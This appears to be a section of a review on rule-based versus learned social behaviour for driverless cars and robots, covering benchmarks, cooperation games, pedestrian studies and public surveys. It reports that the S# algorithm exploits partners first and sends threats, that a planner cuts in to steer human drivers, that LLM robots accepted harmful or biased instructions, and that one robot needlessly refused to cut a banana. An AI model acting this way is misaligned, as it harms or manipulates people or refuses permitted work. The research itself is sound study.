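Learned planners have mostly caught up with the rule-based planner PDM-Closed, which scores just over 92 in both replayed and reactive traffic. *CaRL* (2025) trained a planner by trial and error with simple rewards instead of having it imitate people, and reached 91.3 in replayed traffic and 90.6 in reactive traffic. This suggests that imitation was a bigger handicap in 2023 than learning itself.

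In *Mosaic*, Le Large, Steiner and colleagues (2026) give a more recent comparison. It includes GIGAFLOW, a closed-source planner that learned by trial and error, and FlowDrive, which learned from recorded driving. The last column is for interPlan, which *Flow Matching-Based Autonomous Driving Planning with Advanced Interactive Behavior Modeling* (2025) describes as 335 specially altered scenes outside the range of the training data.

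| Planner | Replayed traffic | Reactive traffic | interPlan |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDM (formula) | 75.6 | 77.3 | 31.2 |
| PDM-Closed (formula and penalties) | 92.8 | 92.1 | 41.2 |
| FlowDrive (learned) | 91.2 | 85.4 | 37.0 |
| GIGAFLOW (learned) | not given | 93.8 | not given |
| FlowDrive with added rules | 94.8 | 93.0 | 44.1 |
| Mosaic (hybrid) | 95.6 | 94.2 | 54.1 |

Mosaic takes one proposed path from each of two planners, PDM-Closed and the rule-assisted FlowDrive. A shared check rejects any path predicted to cause a crash within two seconds, and a scoring function picks between those that remain. If both paths fail the check, the car makes an emergency stop. Each planner alone caused 25 collisions, and Mosaic caused 16. But Mosaic's emergency stop brakes about twice as hard as the planners' own versions, so some of the improvement may come from harder braking.

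The interPlan column matters most here because it comes closest to testing situations that nobody listed. Every planner scores much lower on it. FlowDrive does slightly worse than PDM-Closed in these unfamiliar scenes, although it should do better if learning from people gave a car general competence. The highest score is only 54, from a planner in which a formula and a network compete under a fixed safety check.

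Written rules can also correct behaviour that a network learns from people. In an example from *Plan-R1* (2025), two planners trained on human driving copied a driver who was speeding. The Plan-R1 planner, which had further training with rewards based on written rules, kept to the limit. Le Large and colleagues mention planners that reason in words as a recent trend, but include none in their comparison.

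### Why replayed traffic can't test manners

In replayed traffic, every other road user repeats its recorded movements, whatever the tested car does. Suppose a driver in the recording slowed down to let another car merge. A planner that signals and waits will get the gap, and so will one that barges in, because the driver slows at the same moment in both runs. If the planner merges two seconds earlier than the human did, the driver behind still won't slow down until the recorded moment, even if that causes a crash. The simulation therefore can't show how other road users would respond to courteous or rude driving.

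Making the other cars react helps less than one might expect. In nuPlan's reactive mode, they stay on the centre line and set their speed with the IDM formula, which accounts only for the vehicle ahead, so they brake for whatever appears in front of them. Dauner and colleagues describe replayed cars as too aggressive and these reactive cars as unrealistically passive. Because the reactive cars always give way, a pushy planner could do very well in this mode.

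Le Large and colleagues also scored the path that the human driver took in the recording. It earned 93.5 when the other cars replayed their recorded movements, but only 80.3 when they followed the formula. The path was the same in both tests, but the human had driven it in response to the recorded drivers, whom the formula had replaced.

*nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) replaced the IDM formula with simulated drivers trained on real traffic. This shrank the gap between simulation and recordings in how close cars came to colliding, one measure of realism, by about three-quarters. The new drivers' paths were almost as varied as those of real drivers. Nearly 5% of the new drivers left the drivable area, about the same as in the recordings, whereas none of the IDM cars did.

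In this livelier traffic, learned planners looked better relative to rule-based ones. They may handle interaction better, or they may have benefited because the simulated drivers and many of the learned planners were trained on similar recordings, so each behaves much like the traffic in the other's training data.

*Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) identifies a bias in the scoring as well. Parts of the nuPlan score measure how closely a car follows the recorded human driver, so planners that don't imitate people lose points for taking a different but equally good path. Researchers could remove this bias without changing the simulator. The ranking of written and learned planners therefore depends partly on the other road users in the simulation and partly on how the benchmark is scored.

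### A model of a careful driver as a yardstick

In June 2026, Waymo (2026) introduced the Reference Driver (ReD), which it developed with Delft University of Technology. Although ReD is based on a rather general theory, Waymo uses it to judge how well its driverless cars avoid crashes, not to drive them.

*Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) models drivers using active inference, a theory from computational neuroscience which holds that living things act to keep surprise low. An agent expects and prefers certain observations, and it chooses the plan most likely to produce them, giving some extra weight to plans that reduce its uncertainty. A driver, for instance, expects to stay in her lane at her usual speed without hitting anyone. When an oncoming car drifts towards her, her current plan stops fitting what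 she sees, and surprise builds until she looks for a new one.

The model predicts when a driver will respond, whether she will brake or swerve, and how hard. In one run, two cars are travelling at 15 metres a second, 1.5 seconds apart, when the front one brakes. The modelled driver takes 0.6 seconds to notice that the car ahead is growing larger in her view. Her surprise takes another 0.6 seconds to reach the threshold for a new plan, and she takes 0.2 seconds to move her foot to the brake, for a total response time of 1.4 seconds.

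The model uses social norms to predict what the other car will do. It generates many possible paths and favours those in which the other driver behaves properly, such as by staying in lane. Once that driver breaks the norm, the model's predictions no longer assume good behaviour. The model is based on a general theory, but it needed a few scripted expectations to produce sensible driving. To save computing time, Schumann and colleagues wrote in the relevant norm separately for each type of scene. They also assumed that the other car wouldn't react.

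The researchers fitted the model by hand to two kinds of near-collision, then tested it on a third with the same settings. They report that it closely reproduced human behaviour, but when an oncoming car strayed only slightly into the lane, the model typically steered at least half a second later than people did.

The model also reproduced people's failures. In a driving simulator at the University of Leeds, an oncoming car steered straight at participants at a moderate angle, and most of them crashed. The model crashed in 82% of its runs. When the researchers let it consider ten times as many plans, it crashed in 52%.

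ReD is therefore more useful for assessing a robotaxi than for driving one. A robotaxi has no foot to move and can compare far more plans than a startled person, so copying ReD would add human limitations for no benefit. An assessor, though, needs those limitations. Suppose a driverless car hits an oncoming vehicle that swerved. If ReD nearly always avoids the crash in reruns of the scene, the engineers have a fault to find. If ReD crashes in four runs out of five, a careful person would probably have crashed too. Dent (2026), in *Waymo made a virtual human driver to improve its robotaxis*, reports that Waymo compares ReD to a crash dummy, which also stands in for a person without driving the car.

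ReD needs outside checking because four of the paper's seven authors work at Waymo, the company it measures, though Waymo has released the research code for non-commercial use. Somebody must also decide how careful the reference driver should be, because a model fitted to ordinary participants describes typical driving, which may fall short of good driving. The published tests cover only near-collisions, so they can't show whether ReD could judge a car that blocks a lane for ten minutes or forces its way through a merge.

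### General and specific rules for other robots

Robots that run on language models allow a more direct comparison between general principles and specific rules, because engineers can write either in plain English. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, makes this comparison using 339 robot constitutions, which are sets of written rules that the model receives along with each request. The constitutions range from a single line to hundreds of rules.

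The questions in their benchmark, ASIMOV, are about whether an instruction is undesirable in a given scene. The researchers took some scenes from photographs of everyday tasks and had software add a hazard, such as a small child next to the robot. They based others on American hospital records of injuries. The score is the percentage of answers that agree with people's judgements, so guessing gives about 50%.

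The researchers tested each constitution twice, using the model Gemini 1.5 Pro to give the answers. In the second round, they told the model that its sense of good and bad was reversed but that it must still obey its constitution. Comparing the two rounds shows how much the answers depend on the written rules and how much on the model's own judgement.

| Constitution | Length in characters | Normal | Judgement reversed |
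|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| "Good Person", two lines, amended once | 929 | 88.8% | 61.3% |
| 32 rules, amended twice | 12,545 | 85.8% | 78.9% |
| 128 rules, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% |

In normal conditions, two lines about being a good person did as well as a document more than 300 times as long. A one-point difference is too small to matter. When the model's judgement was unreliable, the long constitution was ahead by almost 20 points. Sermanet and colleagues explain this with the rule "Do not exit the fenced area", which a model can apply without any idea of what goodness is. General principles rely on the judgement of whatever interprets them, so they suit a robot whose judgement engineers already trust. (The model without a constitution had to answer a slightly different question, which put it at a disadvantage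 in the second round.)

The experiment also bears on Kaplan's worry about endless exceptions. To amend a rule, the software generates a case in which following it would be wrong, then rewrites the rule to allow for that case. Asimov's first law, for example, might stop a robot from performing life-saving surgery because surgery injures the patient. Ten rounds of amendment raised the 128-rule constitution's average over both tests from 74.5% to 84.3%, but also lengthened the constitution from about 12,500 characters to nearly 300,000, roughly the length of a short novel. For Asimov's laws, ten rounds lowered the average from 75.1% to 67.7%.

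After many amendments, the rules tended to become both general and wordy, so the two approaches may become more alike. The 32-rule version in the table looks like the more practical compromise because it averages 82.3% and a person could read it in about ten minutes.

Applying specific rules still takes some common sense. In a live demonstration, the model refused to let somebody cut a banana because its constitution required care with fragile items. Sermanet and colleagues want people to review and edit any constitution before using it.

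ASIMOV tests whether a model recognises a bad instruction, which is only part of social competence. It has no questions about how close to walk behind a stranger or when to let somebody go first, so a robot could pass and still force people on a pavement to move out of its way. Gemini 1.5 Pro is an old model by 2026, so the difference in scores between constitutions is more informative than the scores themselves.

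### How much driving a benchmark contains

The 1,118 nuPlan scenes total about 4 hours and 40 minutes of driving. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the rate of fatal accidents for human drivers at one per million hours, so a test of this size is too small to provide useful evidence about deaths. Even if a planner caused no collisions in any of the scenes, its collision rate could still be as high as one in 373 similar scenes, at 95% confidence.

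A benchmark is much better for comparing designs and finding out why one fails, because researchers can change one thing and keep the rest of the traffic the same. Pal and colleagues could blank out half of a driver's lidar beams and watch lanes form, which nobody could try on a public road. A good score is a reason to test a planner among people, who may react to a driverless car in ways not found in recordings of ordinary traffic.

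## Experiments with people

Real people, unlike simulated road users, can bargain with a machine, misread it or lose patience. The most ambitious test of whether a machine can get along with people used simple games instead of traffic.

### A program built to cooperate with anyone

In *Cooperating with machines*, Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018) set out to write a program that could form a working relationship with any partner in any two-player game played over many rounds. The players' interests partly conflict, as when two drivers both want to go first through a narrow gap. In the paper's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best-known game of this kind, both players earn 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 points and the other player earns nothing.

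They first compared 25 algorithms on 144 types of game, ranking them on six measures at three game lengths (100, 1,000 and 50,000 rounds). S++ came first in 15 of the 18 rankings and second in the other three. Generous tit-for-tat, a rule that copies the partner's last move but sometimes forgives a defection, does well in the Prisoner's Dilemma. However, its average rank across all the games was about 15th. This supports Kaplan's side, because a simple rule that suited one familiar situation worked badly in others.

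S++ did less well with people. In four games, it and its human partners cooperated in fewer than 30% of rounds, although pairs of people also failed to cooperate consistently. People often reach agreement by talking, so the researchers gave the program messages to send and a way to use its partner's messages. They called the new version S#, pronounced "S sharp". It works as follows:

1. Before the first round, S# uses a description of the game to compute a set of strategies, called experts. The user studies used 13. Five offer a particular division of the gains and punish a partner who breaks it, and five offer the same divisions without the punishment. The others include a cautious strategy that limits the worst possible loss and a simple learner that adapts to the partner's play.
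2. It estimates the most each expert could earn per round and sets aside those below its aspiration level, which is the average score it currently treats as achievable.
3. If the partner has proposed a plan, it keeps only the experts that fit the plan, unless none would be left.
4. It selects one of the remaining experts, which also determines the messages it sends.
5. It follows that expert for a few rounds.
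6. It moves its aspiration level towards the average score it has just earned and returns to step 2.

The update in step 6 is a weighted average:

new aspiration = λᵐ × old aspiration + (1 − λᵐ) × average score over the last m rounds

Suppose, for illustration, that λ is 0.9, m is 2 and the aspiration level in a Prisoner's Dilemma starts at 4. One expert requires the partner always to cooperate while S# defects every other round. This could earn S# an average of 4 points, so the expert is eligible. Plain cooperation could earn only 3, so it is not. If the partner refuses and both sides defect, S# earns 1 point a round, and after two rounds its aspiration level falls to 0.81 × 4 + 0.19 × 1, or 3.43. After two more such rounds it is about 2.97, and plain cooperation becomes eligible. S# therefore tends to try exploiting its partner first and to move to fair cooperation if that fails.

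The messages come from a small table of states and events attached to each expert. An expert that punishes first proposes a plan and threatens to punish the partner for breaking it. If the partner complies, S# sends praise. If the partner doesn't, S# sends a complaint, announces the punishment, expresses pleasure while carrying it out, and then sends forgiveness. S# stops talking if a partner keeps ignoring its proposals. It also gives less weight to proposals from a partner who breaks promises.

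### What happened when people played it

Crandall and colleagues ran three user studies, in which 220 people played 472 games. In the last study, 66 volunteers played the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken (where each player does best by standing firm while the other gives way) and the Alternator Game, a turn-taking game. They played through a computer that hid whether their partner was a person or S#.

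The researchers counted a round as mutual cooperation if it matched the Nash bargaining solution, the outcome that maximises the product of the two players' gains over what each could guarantee alone. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player can guarantee 1 point. Cooperation gives each player 2 points more than that, so the product is 4. The greedy plan in the example gives averages of 4 and 1.5 points, which are gains of 3 and 0.5, so the product is 1.5.

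Allowing messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, both between two people and between a person and S#. Participants rated S# about as highly as human partners for intelligence, clear intentions and useful messages, and many couldn't tell that it was a program. Pairs of S# cooperated more than pairs that included a person. The researchers attribute this to loyalty and honesty. S# usually kept cooperating once cooperation was established and did what it had proposed, while many people did neither. The researchers estimate that if the human players had done both, pairs of people would have cooperated almost as often as pairs of S#.

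But S# sent more threats and hateful messages than people did, and less praise. This evidently did little harm in an anonymous game for points, but few people would put up with a delivery robot that gloated while blocking their way. The study measured cooperation, which is only one part of acting acceptably.

### How general is S#?

*Cooperating with Machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2017), a preprint of the study, describes S# as the first algorithm that can quickly learn to cooperate with people in scenarios its designers hadn't anticipated. This claim is fair for one kind of generality, because the program had no prior knowledge of its partner and nobody wrote instructions specifically for the game Chicken.

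However, S# receives a complete description of each game before it starts, including what each player can do and what each outcome is worth. A robot at a crosswalk gets no such description. Much of the difficulty of social life is working out which game one is in, such as whether the truck ahead is parked or queuing. The studies with people also covered only five games, all with two players and no hidden information.

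S# and its human partners could talk only by choosing from the same list of 19 scripted messages. This made the comparison easier for S#, because people couldn't persuade, joke or explain as they normally would. In more complicated games, S# used general phrases such as "Let's cooperate" and left the partner to work out the details.

S# combines a fairly general way of choosing a strategy with a phrasebook short enough to read in a minute. The phrasebook works in many games because its messages are about fairness, promises, punishment and forgiveness, which come up in all of them. This is encouraging for designers who want to script a robot's signals, because a short list may work in many situations if each signal accurately shows what the robot is about to do.

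### When the robot couldn't explain itself

In *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation*, Whiting, Gautam and colleagues (2020) put S# into a robot arm with a screen for a face. The robot played a game in which two players take turns picking from nine blocks until each has three. Players earn money for a matching set and lose money without one. The set of squares is worth the most, so the players earn most by alternating who gets it each round. The player who gives up the squares first has to trust the other to return the favour. A safer split gives both players a modest amount every round. In a similar game used by Crandall and colleagues, alternating earned each player an average of 25 points a round, and the safe split earned 18.

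Whiting and colleagues compared pairs of people, pairs of programs and mixed pairs. The table shows the most common result for each.

| | Two people | Two copies of S# | A person and S# |
|---|---|---|---|
| With messages | Take turns | Take turns | Take turns |
| Without messages | Safe split | Take turns | Fight |

Forty-five people each played 15 rounds against the robot. When it gave no signals, they and the robot cooperated in about 25% of rounds. The rate more than doubled when the robot stated its plans, and also when it only showed feelings and awareness, for instance by smiling and following people's hands with its eyes. People earned 76 cents a round when the robot stated its plans and 46 cents when it didn't.

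To check whether the silent robot failed because people dislike cooperating with machines, the researchers had 10 more participants play against a person who secretly picked whatever blocks S# chose. The results were much like those with the silent robot, with significantly more fighting than between two ordinary people. The sample is small, but the result suggests that the strategy caused more of the trouble than the robot's appearance.

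S# chose strategies based only on how much they could earn, whereas people also considered risk and fairness. In 12 of the 22 games in which the robot stated its plans, it proposed at least once that it should always get the squares. People did so in only four. The general method lacked a norm of fairness that most people follow without thinking, and talking only partly made up for this.

A driverless car is often closer to the silent robot than to the talking one, because it has only a few seconds to communicate with other drivers and no set of phrases in common with them. It also rarely interacts with the same driver 15 times, so it can't learn by trying greedy plans and then dropping them. It needs to start with the safe and fair option, which an engineer could write by hand.

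### Cars that follow the crowd

In *Social Cohesion in Autonomous Driving*, Landolfi and Dragan (2018) propose that a car should use the social knowledge of the drivers around it. If everyone is swerving at the same spot, the car should probably swerve too, even if its sensors detect nothing there. It doesn't need a rule for the hazard or a description of it.

The software measures features of other cars' movement, such as speed and direction, for three groups: cars in the same lane, cars nearby on the road, and cars that have passed through the car's current position. For each feature it adds a penalty to the planner's ordinary costs:

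penalty = β × difference from the group's average / variance within the group

The weight β sets how strongly the car conforms. Dividing by the variance makes the car follow a group only when its members agree. Suppose the car is driving at 60 mph and three others are going 68, 70 and 72. Their average is 70 and their variance is 4, so with β at 1 the penalty is 10/4, or 2.5. If the others are going 50, 70 and 90, the average is still 70 but the variance is 400, and the penalty falls to 0.025.

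Landolfi and Dragan tested a simulated car that copies the cars around it in four scenes. The car followed others around a stalled vehicle it couldn't detect, moved over for an ambulance without a rule about ambulances, and sped up in traffic that was breaking the speed limit. In the fourth scene, it left the highway by mistake because the three cars ahead did. A car with an ordinary planner stayed on the highway, but it hit the stalled vehicle and didn't move over for the ambulance.

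They then showed people videos of both cars and asked which they preferred. The reported statistics imply that 12 people took part in each of two surveys. In the first, participants rated the crowd-following car better on safety, frustration and how other drivers would see its passengers. The second survey left out the crash, leaving only the social benefits to weigh against the wrong exit. Even then, 83% (10 of 12) would rather ride in the crowd-following car, and 91% (11 of 12) would rather share the road with it.

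The survey was too small to give reliable percentages, and its designers chose the scenes. Two of the three scenes in the second survey showed the method working. A car that followed other drivers through a red light or into a flooded underpass might have done worse. Participants only watched videos, so they didn't experience the consequences of a mistake, such as missing an appointment after taking the wrong exit.

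The method answers part of Kaplan's complaint, because the car can act acceptably in some situations that nobody listed, even though it doesn't understand them. The method needs human drivers around, and Landolfi and Dragan accept that it is not a permanent solution. It also copies whatever the drivers agree on, including speeding.

### Cars that influence other drivers

An earlier paper by Dragan, Dorsa Sadigh and others, *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (2016), describes a planner that predicts how a human driver would react to each of the car's possible moves, then picks the move with the best result. In a driving simulator, the car could make a person slow down by moving in front of them. At a crossroads, it backed up slightly so that the person would go first. The participants mostly reacted as the planner predicted.

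Nobody scripted the car's move at the crossroads, yet it works much like the nod that Kaplan's pedestrian is missing. But the same method produced the cut-in, which many drivers would call rude. The software searches for any movement that achieves its objective, so whether the car is courteous or pushy depends on the objective engineers give it. Being cut up is also less serious in a simulator, because nobody can get hurt.

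### The ghost driver

Kaplan worried that pedestrians wouldn't know what to do without a driver's eye contact. Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Ghost Driver* on the Stanford campus, when driverless cars there still legally needed somebody in the driver's seat. They dressed a driver in a car-seat costume made of wire mesh, papier-mâché and a seat cover, with see-through fabric over the face. The driver steered with the bottom of the wheel. The car carried fake self-driving sensors and stickers reading "Stanford Autonomous Car". In early trials the disguise convinced more than 80% of participants, according to a shorter paper on the method, *Ghost driver* (Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues, 2015).

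The 2016 study covered 67 people at two sites. At a parking lot exit that crosses a pavement, a coordinator radioed the driver when to set off, so that the car arrived just as a pedestrian was about to cross. Interviewers then questioned the pedestrians who were willing to stop. At a traffic circle, the team only filmed, because the cyclists were moving too fast to interview.

The researchers expected trouble at the moment when a pedestrian would normally look for the driver's eyes. Pedestrians reported seeing no driver, but they managed the encounter smoothly in all but one case. The interaction broke down on the second day, when the driver approached faster, stopped later, and then briefly started again as the pedestrian was about to cross.

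At a simple crosswalk, pedestrians may learn most of what they need to know from a car's movement. A script could provide that information if it kept the car still until the person had crossed. *The Case for Implicit External Human-Machine Interfaces for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) likewise questions the assumption that cars need lights or displays to replace eye contact.

However, a hidden driver controlled the car the whole time and could see the pedestrians, judge their speed and brake the way people expect. The experiment therefore shows that pedestrians can manage without seeing a driver, but it didn't test whether they still need a driver's judgement. A smooth crossing also doesn't mean that people behaved as usual. A later hidden-driver study with 130 people in the Netherlands, *On-Road and Online Studies to Investigate Beliefs and Behaviors* (2020), found that pedestrians did change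 their behaviour.

The disguise has since become a standard tool. *Understanding cyclists' perception of driverless vehicles through eye-tracking and interviews* (2024) lists 11 earlier studies that used a seat costume. In its own experiment, each cyclist passed the car eight times, with the driver hidden for half of them. Because each cyclist encountered both versions, differences between cautious and bold people can't distort the comparison.

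Some other experiments leave out the danger that makes crossing a road difficult. *Pedestrian and Passenger Interaction with Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) criticises one in which pedestrians never walked in front of the car. That experiment concluded that an external display and slow driving made people more willing to cross, but saying that one would cross is much easier than stepping out in front of a moving car.

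### Scripts against language models

Since 2025, researchers have compared scripts with language models in robots that talk to people. *Multimodal-Language-Model-Driven Interaction and Companionship for Service Robots in Elderly-Care Facilities* (2026) reports the clearest advantage for language models. It describes 90 spoken trials, ten for each of nine instructions. A trial counted as a success only if the robot chose the right action and physically carried it out. The language model succeeded in 84 trials (93.3%) and a keyword system in 44 (48.9%).

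Both systems did well on direct commands. For indirect requests such as "I'm thirsty", the keyword system failed every time, while the language model correctly inferred that it should fetch a drink. When people changed their minds partway through, the success rates were 90% and 46.7%. If the nine instructions were divided equally among these three kinds, the totals imply that the keyword system got all 30 direct commands right.

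The script handled every request its designers had listed and none of the others, which is close to what Kaplan would predict. But a keyword list is about the weakest script one could choose, and adding "thirsty" would have fixed the example. The language model, which performed best, also had to choose from actions that engineers had defined in advance, so it combined general understanding of language with scripted actions. Most of its few errors came from ambiguous requests, where it picked a plausible action that the system's rules didn't allow.

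Users' ratings show a smaller difference. *Gaze-supported Large Language Model Framework for Bi-directional Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) compared scripted and language-model versions of a robot that gave spoken instructions and pointed at objects. Usability scores didn't differ significantly. People reported more confidence with the language model (5.6 against 4.4 on average), but this was the only significant difference among several measures, and at p = 0.039 it could easily be chance.

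The comments are more informative. People complained that the scripted robot repeated itself, and that the language model sometimes answered inappropriately or took too long. A designer can fix repetition by writing more lines, but inappropriate answers are harder to fix because nobody knows in advance what they will be.

A more capable model may not help much in a short chat. In *Diminishing Returns of Intelligence* (Volf and Frederiksen, 2026), 19 people talked to robot faces run by three sizes of the same language model, with 4, 8 and 30 billion parameters. Participants showed no significant overall preference for the largest, and didn't find it significantly more natural or intelligent than the smallest. With only 19 people, the study could have missed a moderate difference. People who used AI more often may have been better at noticing differences between the models.

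### Prejudice and unsafe consent

Language models now provide direct evidence for the objection that machines learn people's prejudices along with their manners. Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, tested models on 16 tasks that robot researchers had studied or proposed. In one, the model receives the beginning of a sentence about how far a robot should stand from "a German person" and must complete it with close, moderate or far. The researchers compared the probabilities the model gave each answer, then varied the person's described gender, ethnicity, nationality, religion, disability and age.

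The researchers also asked models how far to trust a co-worker, whom to rescue first, or which of two people to ask to serve coffee. When a task involved two people, they ran it in both orders and averaged the results, in case the model favoured whoever was mentioned first. Models labelled people described as "gypsy" or "mute" untrustworthy, but not people described as "European" or "able-bodied".

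They also gave the models free-form instructions to see whether a robot would agree to things it should refuse. Every model failed. The models accepted instructions that included taking away people's mobility aids and committing sexual predation.

These tests show that a model can be fluent enough to seem socially skilled and still treat people unfairly. A user study with a dozen polite volunteers would probably never reveal this, because few of them would ask the robot to do something harmful, such as stealing a wheelchair. The tests used only text, with no robot or real victim. The researchers also deliberately put each person's identity into the prompt, and the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results don't show how often a current robot would discriminate.

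A robot with a short list of permitted actions can't carry out most of these requests, which is a real advantage of scripts. But if "fetch the object the user names" is on the list, a scripted robot will fetch somebody else's walking stick as readily as a cup. Noticing that the owner needs the stick takes some social understanding.

Azeem and colleagues suggest that if nobody can show that a general model is safe everywhere, it may be better to test the robot for a particular operational design domain. Fixed limits on what the robot may take into account would also remove many biased answers, but a robot that helps guests with luggage may have good reason to notice that a guest uses a wheelchair.

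### Meeting the same machine again

Most people in these experiments met the machine once, for minutes or less. The pedestrians at Stanford had no chance to learn that a driverless car would always stop for them. The teasing that Brooks predicts could begin only after people had learned this, and testing for it would take weeks of encounters between the same people and the same cars.

People's opinions of talking robots could also change over time. A scripted robot that repeats itself is a small annoyance for ten minutes, but may be a serious one for a care-home resident who hears it every morning. The resident might get used to a language model's occasional odd answers and find them harmless, or might lose trust in the robot after one bad answer. A care home can't use the average rating from a first meeting to predict which will happen.

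Short studies are also likely to miss rare harms. Even 90 elderly-care trials without a dangerous action couldn't rule out a rate of one in 30, which would mean an average of one dangerous action a day for a robot that handled 30 requests daily.

Participants in the games and robot conversations had also agreed to deal with a machine and set aside time for it, unlike a person who has to step off the pavement for a delivery robot. The ghost-driver studies come closest to that situation, because the pedestrians were on their way somewhere else and didn't know they were in an experiment. Some were in too much of a hurry to be interviewed, so the questionnaires leave out the people with the most reason to mind a car in their way.

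## Surveys and public consultations

Researchers can't stage a fatal crash to see whom people would save, so they ask people instead. They have also asked about everyday driving, and those answers are more useful to anyone writing a car's software.

### A car that people approve of but won't buy

For *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), the psychologists Jean-François Bonnefon and Azim Shariff and the computer scientist Iyad Rahwan ran six online surveys with 1,928 people in the United States. In one, 182 people read about a car that could either hit ten pedestrians or swerve and kill its only passenger. Of these, 76% said that sacrificing the passenger was the more moral choice. In another survey, which varied the number of pedestrians, only 23% approved of killing the passenger to save one pedestrian, but approval rose with the number of lives saved.

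The answers changed when the researchers asked people to imagine riding in the car with a family member and rate from 0 to 100 how likely they were to buy it. The median was 50 for a car that protected its passengers and 19 for one that would sacrifice them to save a larger group. In the last survey, the median was 59 for an unregulated car and 21 for one that the government required to minimise deaths.

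Bonnefon and colleagues concluded that a law requiring self-sacrificing cars might increase deaths by discouraging people from adopting a safer technology. Suppose, for illustration, that a town's human drivers kill 100 people a year. If everybody switched to automated cars, there would be 20 deaths a year with cars that put their passengers first and 18 with self-sacrificing ones. But if 60% of drivers would accept the first kind and only 20% the second, the town would have 52 deaths a year with passenger-first cars and about 84 with self-sacrificing ones.

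The surveys don't show that sales would fall that far. Participants rated a car they couldn't buy, just after imagining it killing a relative, and real buyers wouldn't be shown the car that way. But the same split has appeared again. In *Toward developing socially compliant automated vehicles*, Dong, van Arem and Farah (2025) describe a 2023 online study by Joo and Kim. Its participants rated cars that save the most lives as more ethical, but they trusted the selfish cars more and were more willing to pay extra for them.

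### The Moral Machine

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan then helped put such questions to a much larger audience. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports nearly 40 million decisions by people in 233 countries and territories. Visitors to a website saw 13 dilemmas per session. In a typical one, a self-driving car's brakes had failed and the visitor had to choose which of two groups it would kill. The groups differed in features such as size, age, sex, social status, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally.

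Visitors most strongly preferred to spare people over pets, larger groups over smaller ones, and the young over the old. They spared the young about three times out of four, 49 percentage points more often than the old. They also favoured people of high social status and pedestrians crossing legally, by about 35 points each. Whether the car had to swerve made little difference.

Awad and colleagues compared 130 countries and found three broad groups, which they called Western, Eastern and Southern. The preference for the young was weaker in the Eastern group, which includes Japan and Taiwan. The Southern group, which includes much of Latin America, had a weaker preference for people over pets and a stronger one for women. Respondents from poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more lenient towards jaywalkers. Those from countries with greater economic inequality made a sharper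 distinction between people of high and low status.

Countries differ mostly in degree. A manufacturer could sell cars that save the larger group almost anywhere without offending local opinion, but a car that gave less protection to jaywalkers would be more controversial in some countries than others. The website's visitors were volunteers, and many were young, male and college-educated, so the results don't represent what whole countries think.

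### What a forced choice leaves out

Visitors to the Moral Machine had to choose which group of people a self-driving car should spare. In a 2020 reply, *Life and Death Decisions of Autonomous Vehicles*, Bigman and Gray also let people choose to treat both groups equally, and most did so for traits such as sex and social status. Forcing people to choose can reveal which way they lean, but it hides that many of them think the car shouldn't consider such traits at all.

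In *How Should Autonomous Cars Drive?*, Meder and colleagues (2019) gave 1,638 people situations in which each action carried a risk of hitting somebody, sometimes an unknown one, rather than the certainty of a death. Many considered braking hard and staying in the lane a reasonable default, even when swerving had a lower expected loss. This supports scripted rules, because an engineer can write that default as a simple rule.

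In *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care* (2019), Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan respond to a practical objection to trolley problems. They agree that a real car is unlikely to face a clear-cut choice between two deaths, but they compare its software to bull bars, the metal bars on the front of some vehicles, which protect the vehicle but make collisions worse for pedestrians. Over many crashes, bull bars change who gets hurt even though no driver chooses a victim, and a car's position between a lorry and a cyclist has the same effect.

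Their answer is a good reason to study how cars distribute risk, but a weaker defence of the Moral Machine's questions. An engineer deciding how much room a car should give a cyclist needs to know whether people would accept slightly more total risk in return for a fairer division of it, and can't work that out from a preference for saving children over pensioners.

Awad and colleagues note that the German ethics commission's ban on choosing victims by age conflicts with the strong preference for sparing the young. They don't claim that the majority should decide, but they advise politicians who follow the commission to expect objections and be ready to explain themselves.

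### May a driverless car mount the pavement?

In November 2018, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which review the law and recommend reforms, asked about more ordinary rule-breaking. They received 178 responses from developers, insurers, lawyers, charities and private individuals. Their *Automated Vehicles* (2019) gives the following figures, which don't always include the number of opponents.

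| Should an automated car ever be allowed to... | Replies | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| mount the pavement to let an emergency vehicle pass? | 124 | 70 | not given |
| mount the pavement to avoid a collision? | 124 | 64 | not given |
| mount the pavement to keep traffic moving? | 124 | 46 | not given |
| exceed the speed limit within accepted tolerances? | 123 | about 60 | about 60 |
| edge through pedestrians? | 125 | about 30 | about 60 |

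These figures can't show what the public thinks, because a national motoring organisation and a private individual each count as one reply. The reasons respondents gave are more useful.

Most respondents who supported letting self-driving cars mount the pavement argued that the cars should have the same options as a human driver. The strongest objections concerned swerving at speed. Transport Systems Catapult, a technology centre, said that swerving would very rarely be the best course where the limit is 30 mph, and that someone the sensors couldn't detect might step out of a garden. Another respondent warned that hitting the kerb could burst a tyre.

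Making way for an ambulance is easier to script, because the car can stop, check that the pavement is empty and climb the kerb slowly. A bus and coach association suggested a speed limit of about 5 km/h. Volvo proposed that a car whose operational design domain includes the pavement must be able to deal with the conflicts it could cause there. London's Metropolitan Police wanted the car always to obey the law and leave any departure from it to the person in charge of the vehicle. This combines a script with a human fallback, but the fallback wouldn't work in an empty taxi.

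The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission did not discuss Kaplan's pavement robot because they had no mandate to consider robots that travel on pavements or footpaths.

### Speeding and edging forward

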